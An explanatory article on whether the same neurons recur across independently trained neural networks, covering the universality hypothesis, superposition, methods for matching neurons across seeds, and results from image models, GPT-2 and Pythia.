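# Universal Neurons Across Independently Trained Networks, and Whether They Appear in Transformers Trained on Games

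## What would it mean for two networks to have the same neuron?

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets through small corrections over many examples. It builds its output from simple units called neurons, each of which produces one number for each piece of input. Nobody assigns these neurons a job, yet when researchers train two networks separately, they find that some neurons in one fire (produce a large number) on nearly the same inputs as a neuron in the other. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what networks do from their internal workings, studies these recurring neurons. Most of the work concerns image and language models, but the question also arises for networks trained on board games such as Othello, where the rules give a known standard for checking a neuron.

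### A neuron in a transformer

Current language models use a design called the transformer. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words (or, in a game, moves), and predicts the next one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer as keeping a vector, called the residual stream, at every position in the sequence. The vector starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token at that position. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back, so after any layer the vector is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for each possible next token.

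A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one position to another, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The neurons discussed here are in the feed-forward layers, also called MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

If $\mathbf{x}$ is the stream vector at some position, after a routine rescaling, then neuron $j$ has the activation

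$$a_j = \sigma(\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}^{j} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_j).$$

The neuron multiplies each entry of $\mathbf{x}$ by an input weight, sums the products, adds a constant $b_j$ and passes the total through a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to get its activation $a_j$. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) studies models in which $\sigma$ is the GELU, which leaves large positive totals almost unchanged and sends large negative ones almost to zero. The neuron then adds $a_j$ times a vector of output weights to the stream. The input weights determine when the neuron fires, and the output weights determine how its firing affects the rest of the computation. GPT2-medium, one of the models studied, has 98,304 neurons and is small by present standards.

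### What a training seed changes

Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so two runs with the same code, settings and data but different seeds can end in different networks. For *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed set the starting weights and the shuffling of documents before the software packed them into training sequences, so no two runs used quite the same sequences.

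Researchers can vary the starting weights and the data order separately. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) includes comparisons of runs that differ in one or the other. The broad pattern of which kinds of text mattered at which stage of training persisted under either change, though changing the data order may have affected it slightly more.

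Gurnee and colleagues assume that a new seed is the smallest change one can make to a model. If so, neurons are most likely to recur between models that differ only in seed, and the share that recurs is a rough upper bound on what to expect when the architecture or the training data changes too.

### Why the numbering of neurons carries no meaning

It would be no use to compare neuron 17 of a layer in one model with neuron 17 of the same layer in another. Suppose a matrix $P$ shuffles the neurons of a layer, carrying their input weights, constants and output weights along with them. The layer's output (leaving out a final constant) is then

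$$W_{\text{out}}P^{\top}\sigma(PW_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x} + P\mathbf{b}) = W_{\text{out}}P^{\top}P\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}).$$

The first step holds because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, so shuffling before or after it gives the same result. The second holds because $P^{\top}$ undoes $P$, so nothing downstream changes. *Model Merging* (2026) notes that the number of such reorderings is the product of the factorials of the layer widths. Ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and for the 4,096 neurons in one layer of GPT2-medium, the number of orders has about 13,000 digits. The random seed arbitrarily determines which order a training run ends up with.

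Reordering neurons is only one way to change a network's weights without changing the function it computes. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) catalogues others for networks with a single hidden layer. With the nonlinearity ReLU, which keeps positive totals and sets negative ones to zero, one can double a neuron's input weights and constant and halve its output weights. One can also replace a neuron with two copies that divide its output between them, or add a group of neurons whose outputs cancel. The function therefore does not determine the individual weights or even the number of neurons.

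Whether two neurons are the same has to be judged by what they respond to or what they do. To compare responses, researchers run both models on the same text and check whether the two neurons fire on the same tokens, usually by correlating their activations. For example, one neuron that Gurnee and colleagues describe fires when the previous token contains a comma. A counterpart in another model would do the same, whatever its position in the layer. To compare effects, researchers look at the neurons' output weights. Those of another neuron in the study lower the scores of next tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.

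Two neurons can fire together while tracking different things, so correlation is imperfect evidence that they are the same. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Zoom In* that a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies could correlate highly because fur and dogs tend to appear in the same pictures.

### The universality hypothesis and its four levels

The usual form of the wider question also comes from that essay. Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks, which they called speculative. The first is that networks consist of features, which are properties of the input that correspond to directions in the space of a layer's activations. A single neuron is one such direction. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, small subnetworks that carry out understandable computations. The third is the universality hypothesis: "Analogous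 features and circuits form across models and tasks."

Their own evidence for the hypothesis came from image models. They had seen detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in four different architectures, but they called this evidence anecdotal. The hypothesis is still open, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list it among the field's core hypotheses in their review *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

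"Analogous" can mean several things, and Gurnee and colleagues separate four levels at which two networks might agree.

| Level | Two networks agree when they | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | give the same outputs for the same inputs | Both predict the same next token |
| Algorithmic | reach those outputs by the same steps | Both sort a list by the same method |
| Representational | hold the same information internally | Both encode how far into the text a token stands |
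| Implementation | contain individual parts with the same specialised job | Both have a neuron that fires on French text |

When a neuron recurs across networks, those networks agree in implementation. Agreement at every level is usually a matter of degree, and even identical training does not guarantee much agreement in outputs. Van der Wal and colleagues compared their models' answers to multiple-choice questions across seeds using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance. Overall accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but kappa settled at only about 0.5.

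Networks can also agree at one level and differ at another. The best-known dispute over this concerns addition on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks learn different algorithms for this, depending on architecture and settings. In the "Clock" algorithm, the network treats each number as an angle and adds the angles. For 8 + 6, it adds 240° and 180° to get 420°, which is the same as 60°, or two o'clock. In the "Pizza" algorithm, the network treats the numbers as clock hands and adds them as arrows. Their sum points halfway between them, at 210°, which still determines the answer because twice 210° is 420°. Adding arrows is simpler, because adding angles requires multiplying parts of the two inputs together. But the length of the combined arrow depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and the arrows for opposite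 hours cancel out completely.

On this account, the networks compute the same function with different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They took trained models released by Zhong and colleagues and analysed all the neurons tuned to the same frequency as a group. In both the supposed Clock network and the Pizza network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group's activity, and the points formed the flat disc that adding arrows produces. The Clock network's activity also depended on the distance between the two numbers, which was supposed to be characteristic of the Pizza network. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues (2025) likewise find one abstract algorithm in both kinds of network, despite low-level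 differences.

The reply has the better evidence because it covers the original models and many new ones. But the similarity it reports is in the shape that a group of neurons forms together, which doesn't establish whether any single neuron in one network has a match in the other.

Theiss and colleagues show that networks can compute the same function while representing their inputs very differently. They trained networks of two neurons to compute XOR (output one when exactly one of two inputs is one). Different random starts led to six distinct networks in two families, which grouped the inputs in nearly unrelated ways. Because the families also gave different outputs on inputs other than the four that define the task, the researchers then built wider networks that compute exactly the same function on every input. The internal similarities between inputs are still nearly uncorrelated across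 these networks.

### When features and neurons do not line up

Two networks can represent the same features with different neurons. For the search for recurring neurons, the most important reason is that a network's features can be rotated relative to its neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two features and two neurons. In one network, each feature has its own neuron. In the other, the two feature directions are rotated by 45°, so a unit of feature A, which gave the activations (1, 0) in the first network, gives roughly (0.71, 0.71), and a unit of feature B gives (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, so neither matches a neuron in the first network. No information is lost, since rotating back recovers everything, and a linear readout works equally well on either network.

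Yao and Feucht (2024), in their course notes *Universality*, also distinguish the search for individual neurons in different models that fire on the same pattern from research on whether models place the same inputs close together.

A neuron that responds to one coherent feature is monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They checked whether these shared some subtle property and concluded that they did not.

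The nonlinearity is why features might line up with neurons rather than with arbitrary directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say that a layer has a privileged basis when something in the architecture makes its coordinate axes special. In a feed-forward layer, $\sigma$ does this by acting on each axis separately. Shuffling the axes before $\sigma$ gives the same result as shuffling them after it, as the algebra above showed, but this is not true of rotation. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating that by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating (1, −1) first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The nonlinearity therefore treats a feature that lies along one neuron's axis differently from one that lies at an angle, which can lead training to place features on single neurons but does not guarantee it.

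The residual stream has no nonlinearity of this kind. In theory, one could rotate it, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the network's output, so its individual coordinates should be arbitrary, but in practice they are not entirely so. Researchers at Anthropic, in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate.

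Superposition has the opposite effect. A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Shi and colleagues give the smallest case, in which two features share one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, and each feature is either 0 or 1. A positive $h$ means that the first feature is present, and a negative $h$ means that the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel and $h$ is 0, just as it is when neither is present. If each feature independently occurs on 1% of inputs, both occur together on one input in 10,000, and a readout with a ReLU recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. A linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are. Rare features can therefore overlap with little loss of information, provided that the readout is nonlinear.

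Olah and colleagues saw what looked like superposition in InceptionV1. One layer contains a clean car detector, and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as in the 45° example, where the two directions don't overlap. Superposition does lead to polysemanticity, because a network with more features than neurons has to use some neurons for several features. A second training run might well assign features to neurons differently, and then a polysemantic neuron would have no counterpart even if both networks stored the same features. Gurnee and colleagues therefore started from the hypothesis that neurons that recur across networks are more likely to be monosemantic.

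### What turns on the answer

Explaining even one circuit can take months of manual work, and the explanation is more valuable if it also applies to other networks. Olah and colleagues imagined that, if universality held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look for its entries in each new model. They compared the opposite case to a biology in which every species had cells with entirely different parts. Researchers would then have to pick the few models that matter most to society, they wrote, "and hope they stop changing every year".

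Gurnee and colleagues similarly argue that the answer affects what researchers should work on. If circuits differ in every model, automated methods that track higher-level representations are a better use of effort than working out each circuit's details by hand. If only some mechanisms recur, those are probably more fundamental and should be studied first. Finding few recurring neurons would not by itself show which case holds, because networks may share features that neither of them stores on single neurons.

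## How are neurons matched across networks, and when does a match count?

Correlating every neuron in one network with every neuron in another gives a table of similarities. Researchers have used several rules to decide which entries count as matches, and these rules can produce quite different matches for the same two networks.

### Correlating every pair of neurons

Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT2-medium models trained from different seeds, using one of them, model $a$, as the reference. They ran the models on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and left out padding, newlines and the special token that begins each sequence. For neuron $i$ in model $a$ and neuron $j$ in another model $m$, they computed the Pearson correlation

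$$\rho_{i,j}^{a,m} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(v^i - \mu_i)(v^j - \mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i \sigma_j},$$

where $v^i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ at a token, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its mean and standard deviation over all the tokens. The correlation is 1 when the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. It ignores scale, so a neuron whose activations are all twice as large as its counterpart's still has a correlation of 1 with it.

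Each model has 98,304 neurons, so two models have about 9.7 billion pairs of neurons to compare. The two models together produce about 20 trillion activations over this much text. Gurnee and colleagues avoided storing these by keeping running totals of each neuron's activation, its square, and the product of activations for every pair, which are all the formula requires.

For each neuron in model $a$, they then kept only its highest correlation with any neuron in model $m$, in any layer. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) had used the same best-match rule on four image networks with different random starting weights, but compared neurons only within the same layer. Under this rule, several neurons in one network can have the same best match in the other.

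### Subtracting a rotated baseline

A best correlation of, say, 0.6 is hard to interpret by itself. It is the highest of nearly 100,000 values, and a neuron may correlate with many neurons in the other model because they all follow some broad pattern in the text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after scrambling the neurons in each layer of model $m$. They multiplied the layer's activations by a matrix of normally distributed random numbers, which is approximately a rotation, so each scrambled unit is a random weighted sum of all the real neurons in that layer.

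Let $r_m(i)$ be the highest correlation of neuron $i$ with any real neuron in model $m$, and let $b_m(i)$ be its highest correlation with any scrambled unit, which serves as the baseline. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the difference between the two, averaged over the $n$ other models:

$$\text{excess}(i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m}\bigl[\,r_m(i) - b_m(i)\,\bigr].$$

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5.

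The scrambled layers hold practically the same information as the real ones, on the same tokens and with the same number of candidates, but none of their units corresponds to a single neuron. The subtraction therefore measures how much better real neurons match than arbitrary directions in the same layers do.

Suppose neuron $i$ has one perfect counterpart in a layer of 4,096 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance. A random mixture of the 4,096 typically has a correlation of about 1/64, or 0.016, with neuron $i$, and the best of 4,096 such mixtures reaches about 0.06. The baseline is therefore low, and subtracting it leaves nearly all of the neuron's correlation as excess. If neuron $i$ instead follows a pattern shared across the whole layer, many random mixtures follow it too. The baseline is then high, and subtracting it removes most of the correlation.

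In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) gradually rotated the activations of image networks and found that the average correlation between matched neurons fell steadily. This held for networks that differed in seed, architecture or training images. In these image networks, at least, individual neurons match across networks better than arbitrary directions do.

### A neuron that passes and one that fails

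The numbers in this table are invented. Neurons P and Q are both in model $a$, and the columns give their results in the four other models.

| | Model b | Model c | Model d | Model e | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, best correlation | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| P, rotated baseline | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.205 |
| Q, best correlation | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Q, rotated baseline | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

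Neuron P has an excess correlation of 0.76 − 0.205 = 0.555, just above the threshold, so it is universal. Neuron Q has an excess correlation of 0.71 − 0.33 = 0.38, so it is not. Their average best correlations differ by only 0.05, but random mixtures correlate with Q nearly half as strongly as its best matches do.

A neuron can also fail because its correlations are averaged across models. If its best correlation were 0.90 in two models and 0.20 in the other two, with baselines of 0.20 throughout, its excess would be only 0.35 despite two strong matches. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same measure but applies the threshold to each pair of models separately, so this neuron would count as universal in two of the four comparisons. Such cases seem uncommon. For the universal neurons of Gurnee and colleagues, the gap between the highest and lowest of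 the four best correlations averaged only 0.105.

### Mutual nearest neighbours

In *Universal Neurons*, a match runs in one direction, from the reference model to the others. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), a study of image models, introduced a rule that requires it to run in both. Neuron $u$ in model A and neuron $v$ in model B match if each is among the other's $k$ most correlated neurons:

$$v \in \mathrm{NN}_k(u; B) \quad \text{and} \quad u \in \mathrm{NN}_k(v; A).$$

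The 2023 study used $k = 5$. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to language models and used $k = 1$, so two neurons match only if each is the other's best match. It set no minimum correlation.

Dravid and colleagues also had to compare models that split text into different tokens. One model might split "unhappily" into "un", "happ" and "ily", and another into "un" and "happily". They cut the text only where both models have a boundary, which here gives "un" and "happily". They then average each neuron's activations over the tokens in each piece, so a neuron in the first model gets a single value for "happily", the average of its activations on "happ" and "ily".

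Without a minimum correlation, some matches will occur by chance. The highest correlation in the table always joins two neurons that are each other's best match, even if the networks have nothing in common. If every entry in a square table were an independent random number, about half of the neurons would have a mutual match. Real correlations are not independent, so researchers have to measure the chance level. Dravid and colleagues shuffled the text positions of one model, which keeps each neuron's range of activations but pairs them with the wrong text. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, compared with thousands on correctly aligned text.

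Shuffling removes any real relationship between the two models, so any matches that remain are due to chance. Rotation preserves that relationship but replaces the individual neurons with mixtures of them. A group of neurons in one network might therefore pass the shuffling test because it carries the same information as a group in the other, even though no single neuron has a close counterpart.

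### One-to-one matching

One-to-one matching pairs every neuron in one network with a different neuron in the other, choosing the pairs so that the sum of their correlations is as large as possible. In symbols, it finds the reordering $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_i \rho_{i,\pi(i)}.$$

There are too many reorderings to try one by one, but the Hungarian algorithm and similar methods find the best one efficiently. This one-to-one matching suits networks with equal numbers of neurons. For networks of different sizes, Khosla and Williams propose soft matching, in which a neuron can divide its match among several partners. The neurons in one network give out equal shares of the total weight, and the neurons in the other receive equal shares of it.

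### How near-duplicates split the rules

The three rules often agree, but they come apart when one network has more copies of a neuron than the other. Suppose that model A has two neurons, A1 and A2, that both fire after commas, while model B has one such neuron, B1, and an unrelated neuron, B2. These correlations are again invented:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| A2 | 0.82 | 0.10 |

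Under the best-match rule, A1 and A2 both match B1, and both count as recurring because their correlations with it exceed the baseline of 0.2 by more than 0.5. Under the mutual rule with $k = 1$, only A1 counts, because B1 correlates slightly better with A1 than with A2. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1, which leaves A2 with B2, a meaningless pair with a correlation of 0.10.

One-to-one matching can even separate two neurons that are each other's best match. If the correlation between A1 and B2 were 0.20 instead of 0.12, pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 would give a total of 1.02, compared with 0.95 for the original pairing. The algorithm would select the pairing with the higher total, although A1 and B1 would still be the most similar pair in the table.

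Li and colleagues suggested the same explanation for their results in image networks. If one network uses six neurons to represent faces and another uses five, one-to-one matching pairs the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron. They found that the best-match and one-to-one rules chose the same partner for most neurons, particularly the highly correlated ones, but where the rules differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. *Rosetta Neurons* deals with duplicates by also matching a model against itself and grouping the neurons that match.

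Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how many of the universal neurons they found in language models seemed to have near-copies in the same model, including 105 that respond to the token that begins a sequence.

The choice of matching rule matters less for the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that best-match and one-to-one matching produced almost the same set of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978, where 1 means identical. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) traces the differences between the two rules to features whose best partner already had a pair. Both studies compare feature directions, not neuron activations, so they do not show that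 the rules agree as closely for neurons.

### What the threshold means

Gurnee and colleagues say there is "no principled threshold" for calling a neuron universal. The cutoff of 0.5 is a convention, and moving it changes the count. In GPT2-small models three-quarters of the way through training, Nandan and colleagues found that 11.33% of neurons were universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% at 0.5 and 2.41% at 0.6.

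A simplified model by Dravid and colleagues helps to show what a cutoff requires. Suppose that two neurons respond to the same feature, but each also responds to other things, which are unrelated across the two networks. If the feature contributes $s$ times as much variance as everything else in the first neuron, and $s'$ times as much in the second, their correlation is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + 1/s)(1 + 1/s')}}.$$

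When $s$ and $s'$ are equal, the correlation is the share of each neuron's variance that comes from the common feature. With a baseline of 0.2, an excess of 0.5 means a correlation of 0.7, so the common feature must account for about 70% of the variance in each neuron. If it accounted for half, the correlation would be 0.5 and the excess only 0.3. A neuron can therefore fail the test even when another network has a neuron that responds largely to the same feature.

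### The effect of having more candidates

A maximum tends to rise with the number of values it is taken over, even when none of them reflects a real similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, analyse this problem for comparisons between whole layers. If $\mu$ is the average similarity expected by chance, $\sigma$ measures how widely chance similarities vary, and $M$ is the number of comparisons, the expected maximum is at most

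$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for some constant $C$. They correct for this by shuffling the inputs many times, taking the maximum again after each shuffle, and comparing the real maximum with those.

The growth is slow, since going from the 36,864 neurons of GPT2-small to the 98,304 of GPT2-medium raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 5%. The amount of text usually matters more, because it determines $\sigma$. If tokens were independent and activations followed a bell curve, the highest of 98,304 chance correlations would be about 0.14 over 1,000 tokens, but below 0.001 over 100 million. Real text doesn't fit these assumptions as well. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) describes another precaution, which is to choose each neuron's partner on one set of inputs and measure their correlation on another. A partner chosen because of a coincidence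 in the first set should then have a low correlation in the second.

Neither precaution removes a second effect of size, which is not due to chance. A wide network has so many neurons to choose from that it can look similar to networks that don't resemble each other. In an example from Khosla and Williams with three small networks, no neuron in X resembles any neuron in Y, but the larger network Z has counterparts for all of them. The best-match rule gives both X and Y a perfect score with Z. Soft matching gives each a score of 50% with Z, because half of Z's neurons have counterparts only in X and the other half only in Y.

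### What a high correlation can hide

The Pearson formula multiplies deviations from the mean, so a few very large activations can outweigh all the others. For example, suppose two neurons' ordinary activity is unrelated and has a variance of 1, but both activations jump by 100 on the same one token in a thousand. These jumps add about 10 to each neuron's variance and bring the correlation to 0.91, although the neurons are unrelated on the other 99.9% of tokens.

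Whether this is a fault depends on why the activations jump at those tokens. If both neurons detect the same rare word, the high correlation is right, and the rest of their activity may not matter. But the jumps could reflect a quirk in how the models handle a particular token. Gurnee and colleagues leave out the token at the start of each sequence, which removes one obvious place for such a quirk.

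The opposite problem arises when two neurons agree on common inputs and differ on rare ones. Suppose both fire equally strongly on commas, which make up 5% of tokens. The first also fires on German words and the second on chemical formulas, each of which makes up 0.1% of tokens. Their correlation is 0.98. Any of the rules would probably count them as the same neuron, but someone who studied the first and assumed the second did the same job would wrongly expect it to fire on German words and would miss that it fires on chemical formulas.

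Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility for near-duplicates within a single model. Very few of these had nearly identical weights, which fits the idea that they respond to the same frequent feature but differ on rarer ones. It also fits another explanation they consider, that several neurons estimate the same feature with independent errors and the model combines their estimates. Activations alone can't distinguish these explanations. The matching rules also don't show whether two neurons have the same effect on the rest of the network, because none of them uses the output weights.

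Replacing the Pearson correlation with a more general measure may not change much. Li and colleagues repeated their one-to-one matching with mutual information, which measures how much one neuron's activation reveals about another's even when the relationship is not linear. The results were similar, and seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same. Both measures still give little weight to rare inputs that cause only ordinary activations.

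The matched set also depends on the inputs researchers choose. Dravid and colleagues matched neurons in two image models first on real photographs and then on generated images. With enough images, the generated ones gave about 93% as many matches as the photographs, but the overlap between the two sets of matches was only about 0.8. For language models, they found that the matched set became more stable as they used more text, and they chose about 10 million tokens to balance stability against the amount of computation.

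### Why counts from different rules do not compare

In Pythia-160M, a small language model with 36,864 neurons, Gurnee and colleagues found that 1.26% of the neurons were universal. Dravid and colleagues found nearly seven times as many mutual matches between two seeds of the same model, with 3,156 matches, or 8.6% of the neurons.

Both studies can be right. A universal neuron must have an excess correlation above 0.5, averaged over the other models, but its best match may correlate more strongly with another neuron. A Rosetta neuron and its best match must each be the other's best match, but their correlation can be low. A duplicate such as A2 in the example can be universal without being a Rosetta neuron, and two weakly correlated neurons can be a Rosetta pair without either being universal, so there is no fixed way to convert one percentage into the other.

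## How many neurons recur when only the seed changes?

Researchers first looked for recurring neurons in image classifiers, and for years their conclusions seemed to conflict. Some found close counterparts for many neurons, while others found almost none. Gurnee and colleagues made the first large count in language models and found that between 1% and 5% of neurons recurred.

### Early results from image networks

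Li and colleagues trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, varying only the random starting weights. Each copy classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of validation images correctly. The first five layers are convolutional, so each neuron is a small pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image. Li and colleagues correlated these neurons' activations over all positions in the validation images and counted how many neurons in one network had a correlation above 0.5 with a neuron in the same layer of another.

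| Layer | Neurons | Share with a match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 83% |
| 2 | 256 | 63% |
| 3 | 384 | 37% |
| 4 | 384 | 8% |
| 5 | 256 | 25% |

Across the five layers, about 35% of neurons had such a match. These matches are based on plain correlations, with no rotated baseline subtracted, so they are easier to find than matches based on the excess correlation of Gurnee and colleagues.

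A neuron without a match might have no counterpart in the other network, or several neurons there might together do the same thing. To find out which, Li and colleagues trained a linear model to predict each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. In the first layer, the average error was 0.170 with no penalty. With a penalty that left an average of 4.7 neurons in each sum, the error rose to 0.235, compared with 0.517 under the heaviest penalty. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons predicted almost as well as the full set. From the third layer on, the predictions were poor even with no penalty, and the researchers did not fully understand why.

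They concluded that small groups of neurons in different networks span the same subspace, although the individual neurons differ. This means that weighted sums of one group can reproduce the other. Their evidence for this is good only for the first two layers.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, turned the idea of matching groups into an exact test. Let $\mathbf{z}_v$ be the list of neuron $v$'s activations on all the test inputs. A group $X$ in one network matches a group $Y$ in another, within a tolerance $\epsilon$, if every neuron $x$ in $X$ satisfies

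$$\text{dist}\left(\mathbf{z}_x, \text{span}(\mathbf{z}_Y)\right) \le \epsilon\,|\mathbf{z}_x|$$

and every neuron in $Y$ satisfies the same condition with the groups exchanged. In words, some weighted sum of one group must reproduce each neuron in the other, with an error of at most $\epsilon$ times the length of that neuron's list.

To find the largest match between two layers, their algorithm starts with all the neurons in both and deletes any neuron that the other layer cannot reproduce. Deleting one neuron can make it impossible to reproduce another from those that remain, so the algorithm repeats the check until it finds no more to delete.

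Wang and colleagues ran this test on two common image network designs, VGG and ResNet, with five differently initialised networks in each experiment. In most convolutional layers few neurons passed, and in deep networks almost none did. Layers near the input and output were more alike across networks, which the researchers attributed to the networks sharing the same input images and target labels. Even in those layers, very few single neurons or small groups matched.

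This test can be much stricter than requiring a correlation above 0.5. Two individual neurons match only if the cosine of the angle between their activation lists is at least $\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}$ in absolute value, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. A tolerance of 0.5 therefore requires a cosine of at least about 0.87. When both neurons have a mean activation of zero, the cosine equals the correlation, so a pair with a correlation of 0.5 would pass only if the tolerance were at least about 0.87. Wang and colleagues asked whether the networks had learned different representations or whether subspace matching was the wrong measure.

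If researchers reorder the neurons of one wide network to match another and then average the two sets of weights, the result can work nearly as well as the originals. This had seemed to suggest that wide networks learn nearly the same neurons. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) examined this evidence in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* by making a ResNet up to 32 times wider. Averaging worked better as width increased, even without the reordering, but the average quality of the one-to-one match between neurons hardly changed. Brown and colleagues attributed much of the improvement to wide networks being more robust to noise, so that mixing in another network's weights does less damage.

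Two trained networks also matched less well than two untrained networks with random weights, except at the narrowest widths. This is evidence against the idea that training makes neurons in general converge on the same set. A small number of neurons could still match very closely, because the measure averages over every neuron and poor matches elsewhere could hide them.

A second experiment by Brown and colleagues tested whether the choice of neurons matters. They took a trained image classifier with 92% accuracy, applied a random rotation to one layer just before its nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones. The later layers could not learn to compensate, as they could have if any set of directions served equally well as neurons. When the researchers did this to one layer after another, the error rose about as much as if those layers had kept their random starting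 weights. A network therefore needs a good set of neurons, though which good set it finds depends on where training starts.

The differences may begin early in the network. Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of layers from one trained network into a new one, froze them, and trained the rest from a new random start. The later neurons in the two networks then matched much more closely.

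*Rosetta Neurons* looked for matches between image networks that differed in architecture and training objective as well as seed. It compared five networks that analyse images with three that generate them. Using 1,600 generated images, it matched the neurons of each analysing network with those of a generator, and kept the generator's neurons that had a match in every analysing network. After grouping near-duplicates, about 50 shared concepts typically remained, including colours, outlines and parts of objects.

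A generator reproduced real photographs more faithfully when the researchers adjusted its input so that its neurons followed the activations of their matched counterparts. One match also illustrates the limits of correlation, because two neurons that seemed to detect a dog's tongue both fired where the tongue would usually be in a picture where it was not visible.

These findings are consistent with each other if only a minority of neurons recur closely. Such networks would match poorly on average and almost completely fail a strict test, yet a search for the best pairs would still find dozens of shared concepts. Khosla and Williams found that neurons match across image networks better than rotated directions do, which is also consistent with this explanation. But none of these studies measured what share of a whole network's neurons match better than arbitrary directions.

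### The count in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues measured what share of neurons recur across seeds in language models. They took five GPT2-small models that differed only in seed and counted the universal neurons (those with an excess correlation above 0.5) in one of them. They did the same for GPT2-medium and for Pythia-160M, which has as many neurons as GPT2-small but was trained on different text. In this table, the counts for GPT2-small and Pythia-160M are calculated from the percentages they report.

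| Model | Layers | Neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 12 | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |
| GPT2-medium | 24 | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.27% |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.26% |

Gurnee and colleagues report that 1.23% of GPT2-medium's neurons are universal, both in the original paper and in the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. But 1,253 out of 98,304 neurons is 1.27%. The discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion.

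The gap between GPT2-small and the other two models is much larger. GPT2-small has more universal neurons than GPT2-medium, although it has little more than a third as many neurons in total. Size alone cannot explain this, since Pythia-160M is as small as GPT2-small but its share of universal neurons is less than a third as large.

These models all have at most about 400 million parameters, because training several large models from different seeds is expensive. Dravid and colleagues have since matched neurons in larger models, with up to 14 billion parameters, but they compared different model families and used a different matching rule.

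### Agreement across seeds and layers

The universal neurons in GPT2-medium match about equally well in all four other models. The correlation between a universal neuron and its closest match differs by an average of 0.105 between the model with the strongest match and the one with the weakest. The average difference over all neurons is 0.049.

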